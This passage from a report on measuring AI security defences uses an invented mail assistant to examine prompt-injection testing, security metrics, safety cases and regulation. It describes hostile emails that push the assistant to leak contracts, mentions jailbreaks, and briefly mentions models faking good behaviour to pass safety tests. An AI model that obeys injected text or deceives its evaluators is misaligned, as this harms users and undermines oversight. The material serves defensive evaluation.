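Worldwide losses are hard to check because attackers hide their failures and victims often hide their losses. The mail assistant's developer can check part of the calculation more easily. Based on the layered test above, about 60 of 10,000 hostile emails should succeed. The developer can send 10,000 new ones through the complete assistant, with users who don't know which messages are tests. If 150 succeed, the estimate was wrong, and the developer can use records from each layer to find where. This checks the chance of success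 for that kind of email, but the developer still has to guess the number of real attempts per year.

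## Why has no agreed method emerged, and what would one have to cover?

Developers can measure how often attacks on a defence succeed and roughly how much effort those attacks take, but they have no agreed way to combine and report the results. Some of the obstacles are older than AI. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, few researchers have compared security metrics with real losses, and many attacks go unreported. AI adds further obstacles because models change every few months and the correct outcome of some tasks is hard to specify. An agreed method would have to account for each of these obstacles.

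### A break can be observed, but security cannot

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a later attack may succeed. A claim of the form "you are not secure unless you do X" therefore can't be refuted, since that would require showing that some system without X is secure. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, since someone may guess it tomorrow.

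A claim that a defence is sufficient can be refuted. If the mail assistant's vendor claims that the approval button is enough to protect the user's contracts, one leaked contract proves the vendor wrong. But if the vendor claims that the button is necessary, no number of safe years without it would disprove the claim. New attacks therefore give developers reasons to add defences, but nothing gives them a reason to remove one. The assistant could end up with two filters, markers around every email and an approval button, and its developer might never learn which of them were unnecessary.

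Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a breach of one account from affecting the others. In Herley's example, advisers treat this as necessary, so someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords has to memorise 4,525 bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi. The passwords account for 4,000 bits, and the other 525 are for remembering which password goes with which account.

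The weaker claim that a measure "improves security" is also hard to refute. According to Herley, if users with and without an approval button suffer leaks equally often, the button's supporters can reply in three ways. The button may matter only when the filter fails, as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have been using an easier route. Or the attack may be too rare for the comparison to show a difference. If one user in a million falls victim each year and the button halves that rate, a year-long trial would need about 47 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

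Herley's partial solution is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and there is no difference, the claim is false. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because nobody can establish that an attacker was motivated enough. Testers can reproduce a condition such as "a stranger with 20 emails, €5,000 and a month". Limiting the attacker in this way also makes the test much smaller. If 1% of that stranger's emails succeed without the button and 0.5% with it, testers need about 4,700 emails in each group for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

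Such a test can also give a developer grounds for dropping a defence. In Yang's test of layered checks, described in the previous section, an extra set of rules made no difference once any three judges were in place. The rules might still help against some attackers, but anyone who wants to keep them would need to show that they do.

Herley's argument also applies to proofs, since they rest on assumptions about attackers. A successful attack will reveal an assumption that underestimates what attackers can do, but no observation will reveal one that overestimates it, so the developer may go on paying for protection that nobody needs.

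*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy. This only works if a claim is precise enough to have a counterexample, so an agreed method must specify the attacker and budget for every result.

### Few metrics have been checked against outcomes

Specifying the attacker makes a claim testable, but doesn't show that a good test result predicts fewer real breaches. Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 on measuring security and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics and reliability theory, along with assumptions that had little empirical support in security. For example, an engineer can often treat a machine part's failures as random, but an attacker who finds a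 flaw will deliberately use it again.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010) objects that the idea Verendel criticises, that numbers can correctly represent security, is too broad. Numbers can't correctly represent health either, but many aspects of health can be usefully measured. The analogy is good, but doctors trust blood pressure because researchers have compared it with later strokes and heart attacks, and few security metrics have been through a comparable test.

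This had changed little by 2025, when the National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* listed risk assessment first and noted that few predictive security metrics are reliable, quantifiable and repeatable. The NCSC is confident that it usually makes sound judgements about how hard a vulnerability is to find and exploit, but worries that this is "more an art than science".

The NCSC has also made data-driven security assessment a research problem. According to the copy of the problem in *Can ChatGPT solve NCSC's hard problems?* (timb-machine, 2026), the NCSC has too few security architects to meet demand, and none can keep up with every threat. One of its chief engineers describes relying largely on personal judgement and advice because there is little good data on whether a system's mitigations are sufficient. The NCSC wants, among other things, a model of which risks each security product reduces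 and by how much, which is close to what this report calls mitigation strength.

Researchers also disagree about what better evidence would look like. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research, despite a decade of calls for the field to be more scientific.

One way to check a rating method would be to rate 40 mail assistants and follow them for a year. If those rated strong leak as many contracts per 1,000 hostile emails as those rated weak, the rating doesn't measure strength, even if analysts agree on it. Leaks should be counted per hostile email, not per user, because a popular product may attract more attacks. Vendors would therefore need to know how many hostile emails their users receive.

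### Nobody knows how many attacks there are

That information is usually missing. Kabay (2009), in *Security metrics research*, complained that victims don't notice some breaches and don't report all those they notice. Kabay also complained that surveys get answers from only a tiny percentage of the people they approach and never verify those answers. The unnoticed intrusions by Anthropic's models, described earlier, suggest that victims still miss some breaches.

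In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked NIST's US AI Safety Institute to add to its draft guidelines a mechanism for reporting misuse after deployment. The NCSC's *The Sociotechnical Security Group Problem Book* lists gathering and analysing cybersecurity data among its open problems.

A reporting scheme can count only attacks that somebody detects, so developers should measure detection too. The mail assistant's vendor could send 100 harmless test attacks to users who have agreed to take part. If the monitoring system detects 40 of them, its detection rate for attacks of that kind is about 40%, and 12 detected real attacks would suggest about 30 in total. The true number is probably higher, because a real attacker tries harder to stay hidden than a tester who reuses known messages.

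The vendor would also have to log which text the model read, which tools it called and what the user approved. These logs contain private mail, which makes them a target too. The NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* tell developers to treat logs as sensitive data. An agreed method should require logging from the start, because a developer who adds it after a breach has already lost the evidence.

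### Results go out of date

Within a year of an assessment, the mail assistant's developer may have changed the model, the standing instructions and two tools, and each change can affect whether a hostile email works.

A result may also not carry over even when the model stays the same. The US digital-rights group CDT (2024) warned that a model developer's risk assessments and guardrails may not always apply to applications that others build on the model. It wanted the US institute to advise developers on how to explain this uncertainty to their customers.

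AISI notes that new agent frameworks, or newly discovered ways around safeguards, can also let users access model capabilities that earlier tests missed.

Every result should therefore name the versions that the testers attacked and have an expiry date. If attacks get cheaper at a steady rate, a simple formula gives a rough date:

months until the attack is affordable = months for the cost to halve × log₂(cost today ÷ attacker's budget)

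If the cheapest attack on the assistant costs €20,000 and that cost halves every four months, an attacker with €5,000 can afford it in eight months. If the cost halves every two months, the attacker can afford it in four. Nobody knows the right halving time for attacks on mail assistants, so the formula is mainly useful for showing a developer how much the date depends on that assumption.

A newly published attack can also make a system easier to break overnight. A test result should therefore expire on a set date, or earlier if the developer changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions or a filter, or if a relevant attack becomes public. A developer who ships updates every week can't repeat a month of expert testing each time. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a small automated test after minor changes and the full test after any change that gives the assistant a new tool or a new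 source of text.

### What counts as a failure?

Testers can't count failures until someone has defined them. *Defining Information Security* argues that the traditional definition of information security as confidentiality, integrity and availability is both too broad and too narrow. For example, a time lock secures a safe by making its contents unavailable. The Svalbard vault, which stores seeds in case of a catastrophe, would be no less secure if nobody could reach them for a while.

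The same action by the mail assistant can be right or wrong depending on what the user meant. Sending a contract to a supplier is a success if the user wanted the supplier to have it and a breach otherwise. If the user asked the assistant to "send them whatever they need", even the user may not be sure whether that included the contract.

The definition of a successful attack can change a result more than a new defence would. In an invented test, 1,000 hostile emails make the assistant send the contract 6 times, send a summary of its terms 14 times, and put a false deadline in the user's daily summary 80 times. The attack success rate is 0.6% if only the document counts, 2% if its contents count, and 10% if misleading the user counts too. A vendor who picks the definition after seeing the results can report whichever figure looks best, so the testers must fix it in advance. They should also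 define a successful ordinary task, to measure any loss of usefulness.

### Who runs the test?

Developers often test their own defences, and they have reasons to stop once the results look good. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually beat defences whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. This can happen without dishonesty, because a person who designs a filter has a theory about how attacks work and is likely to test the attacks that the theory predicts.

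An outside tester is more likely to try something else, but may not be independent, because the vendor usually pays the tester, controls access to the system and can decide whether to publish. A method should therefore require the report to state who paid, what the testers could see, which tests the vendor excluded and whether the vendor could block publication. The Common Criteria provide a precedent for separating developers from testers, since evaluators attack the product themselves to check the developer's claims.

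### AISI's five steps

AISI has proposed a standard process for safeguards against misuse, which covers several of these requirements. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers they should stop and any assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
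3. Gather and document evidence, such as red-team exercises, static tests and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of it or review the developer's own.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification that others can criticise.

In the first step, developers turn policies into testable requirements. A rule against using a model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent this use. That is an improvement, but "prevent" still has to be defined with a budget and a success rate. In the fifth step, developers judge for themselves how much evidence is enough.

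In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI acknowledges this gap and asks which metrics developers should use and which thresholds correspond to a given level of risk. It answers with an example safety case, written with Redwood Research and others.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long written them. The argument divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* adds that the argument should state its conditions and assumptions, so that critics can challenge specific steps.

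*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. A red team tries to get forbidden requests answered, and the developer records how long each member takes to get around the safeguards. Banning testers who get caught would interrupt the test, so the developer instead increases their recorded time by the time a banned user would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

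The developer then puts the results into an "uplift model", which uses the expected-harm formula from the first section. Safeguards reduce harm in this model by making an attempt take longer, so that more people give up before they succeed. The average chance of success therefore depends on how much time people are willing to spend. In this invented example, the safeguards double the time needed, so 100 days of work with the safeguarded assistant achieve what 50 days would achieve with an unrestricted one:

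| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unrestricted assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 days | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 200 days | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | – | 0.35% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

With 20 attempts a year, the unrestricted assistant adds 0.49 successful attacks a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.07. If the developer's limit is 0.1, the safeguards are good enough. If there are 40 attempts a year, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.14 and exceeds the limit, although the red team's measurements are exactly the same. (Clymer and colleagues' published formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unrestricted one. This seems to be a misprint, since they define a separate curve for that case.)

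This is the most complete link yet between a safeguard test and a decision, but the paper calls it a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. Seven of its steps depend on experts' assessments, including whether the test requests are representative and whether the toy model's assumptions err on the safe side. Some of the evidence should also be treated as valid only for a limited time. The example relies partly on a 2024 study for the view that language models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing, and models have improved a great deal since.

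The developer also promises to respond within a month if a new attack threatens to push the risk over the limit. In one simulation, the risk takes three months to reach the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough. But Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle threats that need only a few requests or do their harm quickly.

The mail assistant faces that kind of threat. It can send out a contract within seconds of reading one email, so a response that takes a month could limit the number of victims but wouldn't help the early ones. The developer would need a defence that works without anyone noticing the attack, such as a list of addresses that may receive files.

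| Requirement | AISI's five steps | Clymer and colleagues' safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and budget | Names the attacker, but no standard budget | Yes, for novices |
| Success and failure defined first | Turns policies into requirements | Scores each answer from 0 to 1 against an unrestricted model's answer |
| Check against outcomes | Not a separate step | No comparison with actual harm |
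| Reporting of attacks | Not a separate step | Rewards for reported jailbreaks, but no count of real attempts |
| Versions and expiry | Regular reassessment | Continuous testing and a one-month response |
| Independent testing | Recommends third parties | Testers may be employees, but have no company shares and earn more for successful attacks |

Neither proposal requires the developer to report how much useful work the safeguards prevent, although Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

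*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that current safety cases for AI alignment have shortcomings that established methods from safety-critical industries could help correct. These methods may improve the reasoning, but they can't supply the missing data on attackers. An aircraft engineer writing a safety case has decades of accident records, whereas the mail assistant's developer has very few records of any kind.

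### What laws and official guidance ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not specify a number or a test, but it requires the European Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. These duties meet two of the requirements above, but Article 55 applies to the model and not to a mail assistant that another company builds on it.

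The *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is meant to help providers show that they comply with Article 55, but it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

In their guidelines, the NCSC and CISA ask providers to model threats to their systems and document their decisions. In the chapter on design, the agencies recommend "appropriate restrictions" on the actions an AI component can trigger and "effective guardrails" on its outputs, but these phrases don't specify how strong the defences should be.

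In the United States, NIST published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025 as a second draft for public comment. Like AISI's principles, it is about the misuse of models, whereas the mail assistant's main problem is prompt injection.

Vague wording has some advantages. A law that required an attack success rate below 1% would have to specify the attacker and the number of attempts, and developers would then optimise for that test. A fixed threshold could also be too strict for a writing aid and too lax for an assistant that handles contracts. A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring companies to publish results in a standard form without setting a pass mark. Customers could then compare products and decide how much protection they need.

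### Is expert judgement better than false precision?

Some people would reasonably prefer an experienced analyst's opinion to a number based on guesses, because a figure like 0.07 attacks a year looks like a measurement even when most of its inputs are estimates. In *Some Problems in Quantified Security*, Verendel cites experiments in which people didn't always handle quantitative information rationally, and warns that quantified risk could therefore lead to poor security decisions. A standard form can also lead to box-ticking, as some of the Dutch practitioners feared. The NCSC's sociotechnical group wants to move risk management away from "blind compliance", and tries to balance consistency with a diversity of approaches.

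But an analyst who avoids numbers still makes estimates, in a form that nobody can check. Herley points out that when people can't test the claims behind their defences, they compare how plausible the assumptions seem. Ion and colleagues' survey of 231 security experts, which Herley cites, found great variation in how much importance they gave to different pieces of advice. The student teams in the STRIDE experiment missed most of the threats on their own checklist without seeming to realise it. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, provided people treat its results with caution.

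The objection is convincing against a single figure for total risk, which mixes measurements with guesses, but much less so against a plain count, such as three successful attacks on 150 mailboxes by a specified attacker. A good report would separate the measurements from the guesses so that readers can replace the guesses with their own.

Numbers can also improve expert judgement. Before each test, analysts could write down how often they expect attacks to succeed. If one predicts 1%, another predicts 20% and the result is 2%, that proves little, but after 50 such forecasts their employer would know whose judgement to trust and on which kinds of attack.

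### A record for the mail assistant

The record below would fit on a page. The figures and version numbers are invented, and the attacker is the stranger specified earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The defences keep a confidential contract from reaching the stranger |
| Attacker | Can only send mail to the user; knows the design of every defence; can practise on an account of their own |
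| Budget | €5,000, one skilled person for a month, and 20 emails to each mailbox within 30 days |
| Success | Any confidential term of the contract, even if reworded or encoded, reaches an address the attacker can read |
| Defence version | Model of 3 November 2026; standing instructions 14; mail filter 3.2; search, draft and send tools; approval button on |
| Testers | Five outside teams, each with the full budget and 30 test mailboxes; the vendor paid a fixed fee and could not block publication |
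| Result | Contract obtained from 3 of 150 mailboxes (2%), against 90 of 150 (60%) with the filter and button off |
| Uncertainty | 0.4% to 5.7% if the 150 results are independent; three teams never succeeded, and the best succeeded with 2 of 30 mailboxes (6.7%) |
| Usefulness lost | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 400 of 500 to 370 of 500; the filter held back 9 of 3,000 genuine emails |
| Outside the test | False summaries, planted documents in shared folders, stolen passwords, and mistakes without an attacker |
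| Check against outcomes | 100 harmless test attacks a month on volunteers' accounts, plus a published count of detected and reported leaks |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes anything listed under "Defence version" or someone publishes an attack that works |

The uncertainty entry gives the best team's result because the 150 mailboxes are not really independent. A team that finds a good message can use it on all 30 of its mailboxes. More mailboxes per team would make each team's rate more precise, but it would take more teams to measure how much attackers differ.

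The test users also need to behave like real ones. If they know hostile mail is coming, they will read each draft more carefully before pressing the button, and the 2% will be too low. The vendor could recruit volunteers for a general trial of the assistant and tell them only that some of the mail is part of a test.

A company with 1,000 employees could use the record to make its own estimate. If ten of them face such an attacker each year, the average result implies one leaked contract every five years, or one every 18 months if every attacker is as good as the best team. The figure of ten is a guess, which the company can replace once the vendor has published a year of attack counts.
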